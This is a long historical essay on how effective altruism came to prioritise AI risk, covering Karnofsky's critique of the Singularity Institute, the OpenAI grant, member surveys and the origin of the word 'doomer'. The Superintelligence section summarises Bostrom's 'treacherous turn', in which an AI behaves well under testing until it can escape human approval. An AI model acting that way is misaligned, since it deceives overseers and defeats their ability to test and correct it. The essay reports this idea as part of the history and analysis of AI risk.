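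Thorstad also objects that Bostrom's figures describe how many people the future could hold. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, so the actual number may be much lower.

### The case from people now alive

These objections are much weaker if AI might kill people alive today. When *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* raised the subject on the EA Forum, one reply reported rough estimates in which preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat on cost-effectiveness, even counting only effects within the next ten years.

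But it matters how much one donor can reduce the risk. In 2010 there were about seven billion people, so Beckstead's one-in-a-billion cut would save seven of them in expectation. The first members of Giving What We Can each pledged about $330,000 on average, which at $3,400 a life would save 97 people from malaria. To do as well for people now alive, the same money would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about one in 70 million. That is still a small reduction, but it is 14 times as much as Beckstead thought he could defend. Saying that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and not 0.001% answers one doubt about tiny probabilities, but it doesn't show that a donation to any particular group would reduce that risk.

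### Karnofsky's verdict on the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky (2012) took up that question on LessWrong on 11 May, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He had been looking into the institute for more than a year. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff in February of that year, and they described projects including a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as diet. GiveWell (2011) also published his exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Tallinn wanted work on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to misbehave, but admitted that it was hard to say so far in advance how useful such tools would be.

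Karnofsky's first objection was that the institute's plan was extraordinarily dangerous. He thought that even if its researchers built an all-powerful AI, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof that it was Friendly, the chance of disaster on switching it on would still exceed 90%. Cryptographers often find that a system with a proof of security is insecure, because the proof contains an error or uses the wrong definition of security. Complex plans usually fail without a chance to test them and correct mistakes, and by the institute's own reasoning a small mistake would be fatal.

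He also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" does the same calculation but then carries out the action itself. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, as nearly all software did, and thought it could even help researchers work out how to make a safe agent.

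His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many separate assumptions, including a sudden jump to an AI far better than people at everything. He argued that if progress came gradually, better tools would change the world so much that theories from 2012 would be useless. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsense.

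The organisation didn't impress Karnofsky either. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw few achievements to support this. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did affect the danger, it would make it worse. He thought that, for the time being, withholding money was probably better for the institute's mission than donating. He still considered existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it save their money in a fund for better opportunities.

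Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. But he didn't accept that tools were much easier to make safe. He thought that most possible designs for a powerful AI were deadly, and that calling one a tool did little to help anybody find the rare design that wasn't.

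A system administrator in the same discussion raised a more practical difficulty. He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, then gave them the power to act once they were reliable, because checking every answer was tedious. Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents in a race for power, and had proposed security measures to stop them, but the administrator's colleagues weren't racing anyone. AI companies have since made the same move from programs that answer questions to programs that act, so Karnofsky's default has not lasted. His doubts about Friendliness theory have held up better, because developers don't write a modern system's utility function by hand.

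The institute changed after the critique. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), staff of the renamed organisation describe workshops on mathematical problems and Yudkowsky's efforts to write up open questions in Friendly AI as fast as he could. Karnofsky, who would later change his mind about AI, was widening his own search. By January 2014, he was close to having brief reviews of every global catastrophic risk, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014).

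### Drift or bait-and-switch

Many outsiders saw the movement's later spending on AI as a change of direction. In the usual account, frugal people who bought bed nets followed their reasoning to an extreme, encouraged by Silicon Valley donors. MacAskill strengthened this impression in 2022 while promoting his book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*. He wrote that he had taken a long time to accept longtermism, and that the thought of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold.

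In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) rejects this history. A doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, she observed the movement's online forums for four years and analysed 4,836 texts. She argues that, from the beginning, effective altruists talked to the public and newcomers about poverty, and to one another about AI, existential risk and other ideas from transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits. She says this second agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and that phrases like "doing good" suited both audiences.

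Some of her best evidence concerns who knew whom. Ord met Bostrom in 2003 and was working with him by 2004. He was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped design its first logo. Beckstead co-founded Giving What We Can's first American chapter at Rutgers University in 2010, and the press covered him as a student who gave to poor people far away. In 2011 he won an essay contest at the institute with part of his doctoral research on existential risk. He finished his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013.

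Existential risk was therefore an early concern, before the money arrived. In the summer of 2010, Beckstead was defending existential-risk work under his own name on GiveWell's blog, where any donor could read it.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped the funding of AI safety groups, goes much further than Gleiberman. In her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), she argues that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members, and that the movement was a Trojan horse. She takes much of her case from Gleiberman, so the two accounts are not independent. Most of the remarks she quotes date from 2013 or later, so they are weak evidence of a plan at the founding.

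### The forum posts of 2011 and 2012

Two of the earlier quotations come from MacAskill, and both read differently in full. In *Giving to the Centre for Effective Altruism*, Pat (2012) asked users of Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, whether the new charity deserved their money. MacAskill replied on 4 June, recommending Giving What We Can to donors who cared most about poverty and 80,000 Hours to those who cared most about existential risk. He could recommend neither to donors who cared only about animals. In a sample of 27 members of 80,000 Hours, 34% of pledged donations were for existential risk. He expected that share to stay at 20% or more "insofar as" new effective altruists started with poverty or animals and then found the arguments about existential risk convincing.

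Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt both leave out MacAskill's "Insofar as", which turns a condition in his forecast into a flat description of how newcomers change their minds. MacAskill evidently thought newcomers did change their minds this way, but he was telling donors where their money might go. Pat had expected 80,000 Hours to project a more moderate image at first, and had already remarked on how open it was to "out-there" charities.

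In November, MacAskill introduced both organisations to LessWrong in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*. He wrote that 34% of a sample of 26 members planned to give to existential risk and 61% to global poverty. In June he had described the 34% as a share of donations, and it is unclear which is right. A reader then worried that people saved from malaria would eat meat and so cause more animal suffering than the donation prevented.

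MacAskill replied that almost all the good of saving a life comes from slightly speeding up technological progress, which benefits everyone who lives afterwards, whereas factory farming would probably disappear within a few centuries. If the benefit to the person saved was *N*, the harm to animals might be 10*N* and the benefit from faster progress 1,000*N*, so saving lives in poor countries was still good. He added in brackets that, "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", reducing existential risk does far more good than saving lives in this way. Weiss-Blatt quotes this condition once but drops it when she repeats the line in her conclusion, where MacAskill seems to declare that poverty hardly matters.

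The rest of the comment supports Gleiberman better than the bracketed line does. MacAskill was already judging malaria prevention mainly by its effect on the distant future, and he cited the first half of "Astronomical Waste" as his reason. This is hard to reconcile with the story he told in 2022. He may only have been trying the argument out, since in June he had called himself highly uncertain about which cause was best. Even so, he knew the argument well and was using it a decade before the book.

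The most damaging document is a 2011 discussion on Felicifia about High Impact Careers, which later became 80,000 Hours. A high-school student had noticed that the group always talked about "lives saved". A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly right. Utilitymonster said the group should talk about lives saved in public, let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and direct resources there later if an excellent opportunity came up. Gleiberman accepts the claim of leadership because several people who knew Giving What We Can talked with Utilitymonster and never challenged it.

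This is advice to say one thing in public and another in private, and later posts contain similar advice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for bringing people into "the actual plot", meaning work on existential risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, thought their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. But neither man ran Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Utilitymonster apparently did help run one of them, and estimated that only 10% to 15% of its ordinary members were interested in existential risk.

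Those members got what the organisation had advertised. Philosophy Now's *The Philosophy of Giving* described it as a group of 233 people who had publicly promised 10% of their income to charities in poor countries. According to MacAskill's November post, it had by then moved $1.7 million to development charities and raised another $68 million in pledges. In an ordinary bait-and-switch, donors' money would have gone to something other than what they gave it for, but none of these posts is evidence that money given for bed nets went to AI.

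The causes also appeared side by side in the movement's introductory material. An early *EA Handbook* has a chapter on human extinction by Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage close to one by GiveWell on giving overseas, and Muehlhauser contributed a survey of the movement's four focus areas. Some people changed causes after making the kind of comparisons the movement recommended. Recumbent (2011), in *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*, described spending seven years of their spare time looking for the most important problem. Recumbent began with climate change, decided that fighting poverty was about a hundred times as cost-effective, and then became interested in existential risk.

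This openness is stronger evidence against Weiss-Blatt's account than against Gleiberman's. People hiding a plan don't usually publish their members' donations to it on LessWrong. But someone who had read only a magazine article about Giving What We Can would have had no reason to look at LessWrong or Felicifia, and could fairly be surprised later by how much the leaders cared about AI.

The posts show that several founders took existential risk seriously by 2012 and that at least one insider wanted to keep it in the background, but that is far from a common plan to deceive. A person can believe in both causes and lead with the one that strangers understand. Gleiberman herself does not doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. A plan "from day one" also doesn't fit GiveWell, whose co-founder publicly explained from 2010 to 2012 why donors should not fund the best-known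 AI risk charity.

Recruits disagreed about whether anyone had misled them. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the leading members cared most about the far future, but uneasy that so little of this appeared in public. With some exaggeration, he compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church. Another member, Jeremy, came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism. He wrote in 2022 that he had never felt duped, because he had always understood effective altruism to mean being willing to change causes.

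## 2014 to 2021: money, careers and institutions move toward AI

In January 2014 Karnofsky and his colleagues began looking into AI as a cause that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, might fund. The couple had one of the largest fortunes in Silicon Valley and planned to give most of it away. Karnofsky's team advised them through a project that had grown out of GiveWell and was named the Open Philanthropy Project later that year. Karnofsky had argued in 2012 against giving money to the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed MIRI, but in 2017 his organisation awarded MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million.

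### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Much of it restated what Yudkowsky's institute had been saying for years, but more carefully and with the standing of an Oxford professor. Bostrom argued that almost any goal could lead a machine to resist correction, and warned that testing might not reveal the danger. A weak system with goals that people would object to would do best to behave well until it no longer needed their approval, so good behavior in the laboratory would not prove that it was safe. Bostrom called the later change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

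In August Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The following January, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, hosted a conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers met people who worried about AI. An open letter that followed called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. It was mild enough for researchers to sign without believing that AI might kill anyone. Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund some of the research.

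### EA Global at Google

Musk and Russell also spoke at Effective Altruism Global, a conference that Google hosted at its offices in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. A panel on the risks of AI was one of its main events. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who admired GiveWell and the movement's work on factory farming, left worried. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he wrote that a movement once mostly about poverty was turning to computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

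Matthews thought this was because the movement was very white, very male and full of people from the tech industry, and the computer scientists among them had persuaded one another that computer science was the best way to save the world. When he objected that the work might achieve nothing, people usually answered with Bostrom's calculation about 10^52 future lives. He replied, as quoted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), that this logic could defend just about anything.

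Two staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered him. They said that people who put AI first were a minority, and that several of the movement's main organisations, including GiveWell and Giving What We Can, still concentrated on the developing world. Just before the AI panel, the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy. The two staff members called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of poor people, conceded that the movement could be self-congratulatory, and described it as a "big tent" with room for many causes. But they said effective altruists should follow the search for the most good wherever it led, even somewhere unexpected.

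The staff described the movement accurately as it stood in 2015, but it was heading where Matthews said it was. His explanation is less convincing. People do tend to overrate the importance of their own work, but computer scientists are also the people most likely to notice a danger from computers. The convert who most influenced the movement's spending had come from finance and had resisted the idea for years.

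### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016. In May, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In September, he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) how he had gone from sceptic to advocate, and said this change was a major factor in the organisation's decision.

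For years, he had been influenced most by how few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He assumed AI researchers had a strong answer to Yudkowsky and weren't bothering to give it, and by 2012 he suspected the answer was his own distinction between tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in machine learning. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer version of his account, he came to suspect that their colleagues had no such answer. Most of them weren't interested in the subject, or feared they would look unserious discussing it.

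Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, Russell agreed with part of it, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unpersuasive. He saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools and agents. Reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, although he didn't take the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. He came to believe that no academic field had expertise in the question, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

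Technical progress had also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for results, and he now thought this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had expected people to be able to inspect how an AI reached its conclusions, but the deep neural networks that researchers were now excited about made this extremely hard.

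Most of this removes an objection to worrying about AI but adds little evidence of danger. If AI researchers had never considered the question, their silence wasn't evidence either way, and Karnofsky was left with arguments whose basic logic he had been able to follow since 2007. He had also come to trust effective altruists more, partly because they had noticed AI early, and he trusted the case for AI risk more because effective altruists had made it. He acknowledged that each of his changes of mind had contributed to the others. He wasn't certain he had been right to change his views, and he still had a lot of sympathy for people who held his old ones.

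Karnofsky was coming to see the appeal of AI risk as a cause, but he also worried that it might no longer be neglected after Musk's gift, and neglectedness was one of the movement's criteria for choosing causes. Over 2015 Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. By 2016 Karnofsky was satisfied that there was still plenty to fund.

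### The OpenAI grant

Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Musk feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would control the most powerful AI, and the founders promised to build AI safely and spread its benefits widely. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. The grant was large even for Open Philanthropy, which had recommended a little over $100 million of giving in 2016, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

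Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms of the grant. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership because it expected to achieve more by influencing OpenAI's decisions than by funding research. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on the risks.

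They also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties meant the judgment was not independent, and disclosing them gave readers reason to treat it with caution.

The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he reasoned that if the money wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million in October, also over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) lists the grant's investigator as Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about existential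 risk on GiveWell's blog seven years earlier.

Some critics blame the grant for helping create a company that sped AI up. One participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* called this a misunderstanding, and remembered Altman as being closer to offering a friendly invitation than asking for money. This defence fits Hoffman's complaint rather well, because if OpenAI could have done without the $30 million, the grant's main effect, good or bad, may have come from a safety-minded funder's willingness to be associated with the company. The same participant said that Karnofsky had urged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is very hard to tell what difference any one director makes.

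### Other ties to AI companies

The wish to influence AI from the inside predated the OpenAI grant. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, Legg told LessWrong readers that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Thiel's venture fund, Tallinn and Musk were early investors. Musk later said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. When Google bought the company in 2014, its founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. DeepMind was not an effective altruist company, but several of its investors had also funded the Singularity Institute or its conference, or soon gave to AI safety research.

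Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. Dario and Daniela Amodei had by then left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. They reasoned that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe, so a company that cares about safety should build them. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major donor to effective altruist causes, led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei in 2017, joined Anthropic in 2025.

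Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried bought shares in Anthropic, whereas Open Philanthropy had donated to OpenAI. An investor may sincerely want an AI company to be careful and still profit if it grows quickly.

### What happened to the evidence

At MacAskill's figure of $3,400 per life saved, the $30 million that went to OpenAI would have saved about 8,800 people from malaria. Counting only people alive in 2017, the grant would have done as much good if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 850,000. It may have done so, but no one will ever be able to measure a change that small, whereas a donor who buys bed nets can check whether child deaths in the area have fallen.

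Karnofsky used to be pessimistic about any project without "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust it and try again. He then studied the history of philanthropy and found many cases in which a donor had achieved a great deal mainly through reasoning and foresight. He recognised that histories mostly record successes, but thought there were enough of them to be worth imitating. He still believed that most effective altruists gave feedback too little weight.

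Some members who favoured the turn to AI feared that the movement would forget what it had learned from poverty research. In the 1990s, development economists such as Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer had begun testing aid programmes with randomised trials, though many of their colleagues thought economics too messy for such trials. People who work on AI could insist on measurement just as stubbornly. They can find out, for example, whether a fellowship produces researchers or whether an argument changes people's minds, but it is much harder to find out whether more researchers make a catastrophe less likely.

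The movement's leaders had similar worries. Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, reported on a survey of people the Centre for Effective Altruism had invited to an annual private meeting. Summing up their complaints in the comments, he wrote that much of the new work outside the largest organisations seemed very speculative and fell short of GiveWell's standards of rigour. Some feared standards would slip further as research moved away from the established causes.

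The faulty deworming estimate conflicted with official disease statistics, but there are no statistics that would show an estimate of AI risk to be a hundred times too high.

### "Longtermism" and *The Precipice*

Around 2017 MacAskill and Ord coined the word "longtermism". Effective altruists had previously talked about the "far future", which sounds remote. The new word made concern for it sound like a position people could defend, and it put AI, pandemics and nuclear war under a single heading. In a 2019 paper MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended a "strong" version, which holds that in the most important choices people make today, effects on the far future matter most.

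Ord, who had once worked out how many people his salary could save from blindness, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. The book estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Unaligned AI is the largest part of this risk, at one in ten. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at one in 10,000.

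He reached the figure by judgment rather than with a model. He started from surveys in which AI researchers gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost every task within a century. His estimate of one in ten implies that he gave such machines about a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe. He argued that humanity controls its future because of its mental abilities, so nobody should be shocked if machines with greater abilities took control, especially since researchers found alignment so difficult. This is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but someone who thought a one in 50 chance more plausible would get one in 100 by the same method.

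Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even a third of his estimate for AI would equal his estimate for engineered pandemics and be more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war.

### How members ranked the causes

Members turned to AI more slowly than Open Philanthropy did. The first survey of the movement began in May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* appeared. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 people who said they could be described, "however loosely", as effective altruists. Respondents could name as many causes as they liked, and 579 supported work on poverty while 332 supported work on AI risk. Of the 813, 211 had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI.

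Anyone could take the 2014 survey, and many respondents came from LessWrong, where people were especially likely to care about AI. LessWrong had promoted the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed it to members. In the comments on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Gregory Lewis, who had given the survey team feedback, compared this to studying Oxford's Christians by asking priests to spread the word. If the Catholic priest is keen and the evangelical pastor declines, most answers will come from Catholics, and a larger sample won't correct the imbalance. Lewis wouldn't have been surprised if LessWrong readers were over-represented by 5% to 10%, and even a factor of three wouldn't have surprised him very much.

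Later surveys have the same weakness, since there is no list of effective altruists to sample at random. They are better for following trends, because from 2015 they asked people to rate each cause on a five-point scale. Poverty clearly ranked first that year and was still the most popular single cause in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*.

In the next survey, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, the leading cause depended on how the question was asked. When respondents rated specific causes, 1,687 people gave at least one their top rating. Poverty received the most top ratings, followed by climate change and then AI. But when respondents had to pick one of five broad areas, 41% chose the long-term future, more than chose poverty. People worried about the long term had split their ratings among AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other risks, while nearly everyone who cared most about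 global poverty had rated the same item.

In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, about 3,000 people rated causes in 2022, and poverty, AI and biosecurity scored clearly above the rest. Some 38% of respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 21% only to causes that help people now, and 26% to some of each. The rest preferred something else, such as animal welfare. When asked whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. By 2024 AI had caught up with poverty. Pedersen and Moss found that about 70% of respondents rated each of them a top or near-top priority, and that AI's average rating had risen steadily since 2015.

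The respondents changed from year to year. The survey team could match only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents to an entry in 2024, when roughly 40% fewer people took part. The average could therefore have risen because members changed their minds, because those who prioritised fighting poverty left, or because newcomers already cared about AI. Some members did change their minds. In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered a question about switching causes said they had done so since joining, most often away from poverty and towards the long-term future.

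Matthews's description of the membership still fit in 2024. The 2,078 people who took that year's survey were 69% men, down from 76% in 2014, and 75% white. Their average age was 32, up from 27. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

### Whether the turn came from the top

Critics have often said that leaders imposed AI on a movement that wanted to fight poverty. The 2019 survey of leaders seems to support them, though its results partly reflect whom the Centre for Effective Altruism considered a leader. On average, the 33 respondents wanted 54% of the movement's resources to go to long-term causes, 24% to near-term ones, and 20% to building the movement and deciding between causes. According to Gertler, six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy and four at Bostrom's institute; his list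 of employers does not include GiveWell. In the discussion under *EA Leaders Forum*, he agreed that the event had skewed towards longtermists.

In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours compared these answers with those of ordinary members. About 450 of the 2,100 people in the 2019 members' survey gave themselves the highest score for involvement. Of these, 48% chose a long-term cause as the most important and 24% a near-term one, much as the leaders had divided their imaginary budget. People who scored themselves in the middle favored work on poverty and climate change. Todd concluded that the real gap was between the movement's core and its newer or less involved members.

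His readers pointed out that this core might agree with the leaders because people who disagreed had left. Others may have stayed but stopped considering themselves heavily involved, since the highest score suggested helping to run a group or working at an effective altruist organisation. One reader said she might look like a convert to longtermism, but she was fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of her own. Todd answered that he knew many more people who had changed their minds than had left over the disagreement, though as an organiser he was more likely to hear from those who stayed.

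A smaller survey, which about 600 members answered in the winter of 2023 to 2024, gives better evidence of what members wanted. On average, they would have given 30% of resources to global health, 23% to AI and 16% to other existential risks. Elsey and Moss compared these figures with an estimate of the movement's actual spending in 2019 and with what its leaders had wanted that year. Members would have given AI more than it received in 2019 but less than the leaders proposed.

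The order of events also suggests that leaders didn't simply impose their views. A large minority of members already supported work on AI in 2014, when Karnofsky was only starting to investigate it, and he later credited effective altruists with much of the attention the subject had received. A committed minority, including several of the founders, persuaded Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, which then paid for jobs, research and conferences that made AI a more attractive cause for everyone else. The surveys can't show how many members changed their minds because of this money, but poverty kept its lead among them for another eight years after Open Philanthropy chose to support AI work.

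### 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving

In 2020, Todd explained that his organisation, 80,000 Hours, planned to spend about half its effort on its priority career paths, 30% on other ways of working on the problems it listed, and 20% on areas such as global health and factory farming. It had also stopped using more familiar causes to attract people, partly because newcomers might feel it was a "bait and switch" when they later discovered its real priorities.

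In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because its staff thought AGI might be only a few years away. Its older articles on other problems, such as malaria, would stay online, but it would publish little new advice on them.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It chose the new name less because of AI than because it wanted to advise many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and it offered these donors funds for global health and farm animals as well as AI. Karnofsky had suggested in 2017 that the organisation might one day advise other donors, but he had left in April 2024, according to an editor's note on Karnofsky (2016), *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*.

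## 2005 to 2022: the word "doomer" before and during its move to AI

When Open Philanthropy began paying for AI research in 2015, the word "doomer" had nothing to do with AI. It had spread ten years earlier among people who expected the world to run short of oil. It then became the name of a depressed young man in a cartoon, and later a common word for people who had lost hope about climate change. The earliest known uses of it about AI date from April 2022.

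### Peak oil

Peak oil is the point at which the world's oil production begins to fall. People who thought it was close feared a severe depression, and some expected mass starvation to follow, because modern farming depends on oil.

"Doomer" was very rare before 2005, but early that year it could already mean someone who expected human extinction. On 23 February Permanently_Baffled, a user of a peak-oil forum, listed five of its most influential members and, "just for a bit of fun", rated their outlooks. An optimist expected no effects, a moderate expected serious effects that people would survive, and a doomer thought it was "all over for the human race". The list had two moderates, two doomers and one "ultimate doomster".

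Some people liked the label, and in August another member wrote about being "a happy doomer". Others used it as an insult, and by September Urban Dictionary had an entry that listed "realist" as one of the word's opposites and gave the example "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add."

They also disagreed about whether a doomer had to have given up. In March 2005 a user called bart objected when another member claimed the label. Doomers "slink into their holes", bart wrote, but this member had produced a book and hundreds of posts, which nobody who thought all effort was futile would do. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, used his website to advise readers to eat lower on the food chain, prepare their homes for the collapse and consider not having children. Like many doomers of the time, he had lost hope of preventing a collapse but still hoped to help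 people live through it.

By 2011 "doomer" no longer referred only to people worried about oil. Garth Turner, a Canadian property blogger, used it for people who stocked up on gold, ammunition and canned tuna and expected house prices to fall by 80%.

### The cartoon

On 16 September 2018 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a drawing of a 23-year-old "doomer". Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018) describes him as a variation on Wojak, a simply drawn man whom internet users adapt to mock different groups. He was the counterpart of an existing character, the "30 Year-Old Boomer", named after the baby boomers. The rhyme helped the word spread and, since "boomer" was already an insult, probably made "doomer" sound more like one. People on the oil forum had already been using the word for 13 years, so it can't have come from the cartoon.

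The captions around the drawing are about the young man's own life. He has no hope of promotion, drinks too much, is at high risk of opioid addiction and hasn't made a friend since 2012. He "cares... but knows there's nothing he can do". None of the captions mentions oil or the end of the world, although a later version of the character, aged 21, despairs about climate change and peak oil.

Within days 4chan users were using the cartoon to talk about their own depression, and one complained that it celebrated defeatism. In November somebody else drew a 24-year-old "Go-Getter", a former doomer who now "has a plan". To people who knew the word from the cartoon, someone with a plan was no longer a doomer, though a doomer on the oil forums might have had one, perhaps to grow vegetables.

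### Climate doomers

The word reached a wider public through an argument about climate change. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in a New Yorker essay, "What if We Stopped Pretending?", that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe. Commentators discussed the essay as an example of doomer thinking, and it was popular in Facebook groups such as Near Term Human Extinction Support Group.

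Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had made a similar case in a self-published paper, "Deep Adaptation". He thought civilisation would break down fairly soon whatever anyone did, and that people should prepare. By March 2020 readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times, and some of them called themselves climate doomers.

The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and thought it was dangerous because it would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change. People who believe that nothing can prevent a catastrophe have no more reason to cut emissions than people who believe there is no danger. This is a serious objection to Bendell, who advised adapting to a collapse rather than preventing it. But it doesn't apply to somebody who thinks the outlook is terrible but that cutting emissions would still help. Mann also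 included *The Uninhabitable Earth*, David Wallace-Wells's book about the effects of warming, among the leading "doomist narratives", which suggests how easily people can be accused of fatalism mainly for describing a frightening future.

### How "p(doom)" began

By then, rationalists had been writing about "doom" for a decade. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, p(doom) began as an inside joke among them in the late 2000s. The earliest known example, however, is a complaint made in reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong. In May 2009 Yudkowsky wondered whether humanity was living on a "failing Earth", one that had handled its problems worse than other possible versions of the planet. Tim Tyler, a programmer, replied that he found humanity's position "pretty sweet" and asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom).

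Tyler suspected that they wanted attention. The astronomer Martin Rees had put a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*, and people had noticed. "Doom sells", Tyler wrote. He also pointed out that people had been wrongly predicting the end of the world for thousands of years. Another reader answered that the world's survival is not evidence, presumably because nobody would be around to notice if it had ended. A third said that there were now plausible ways for the world to end. The third reader's reply is stronger for AI, because a long record of survival is at best evidence about dangers that existed the whole time.

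In his comment, Tyler used "doom" to mean any end of the world and gave no date by which it had to happen, so the ambiguity that Isaac King criticises in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) was there from the start.

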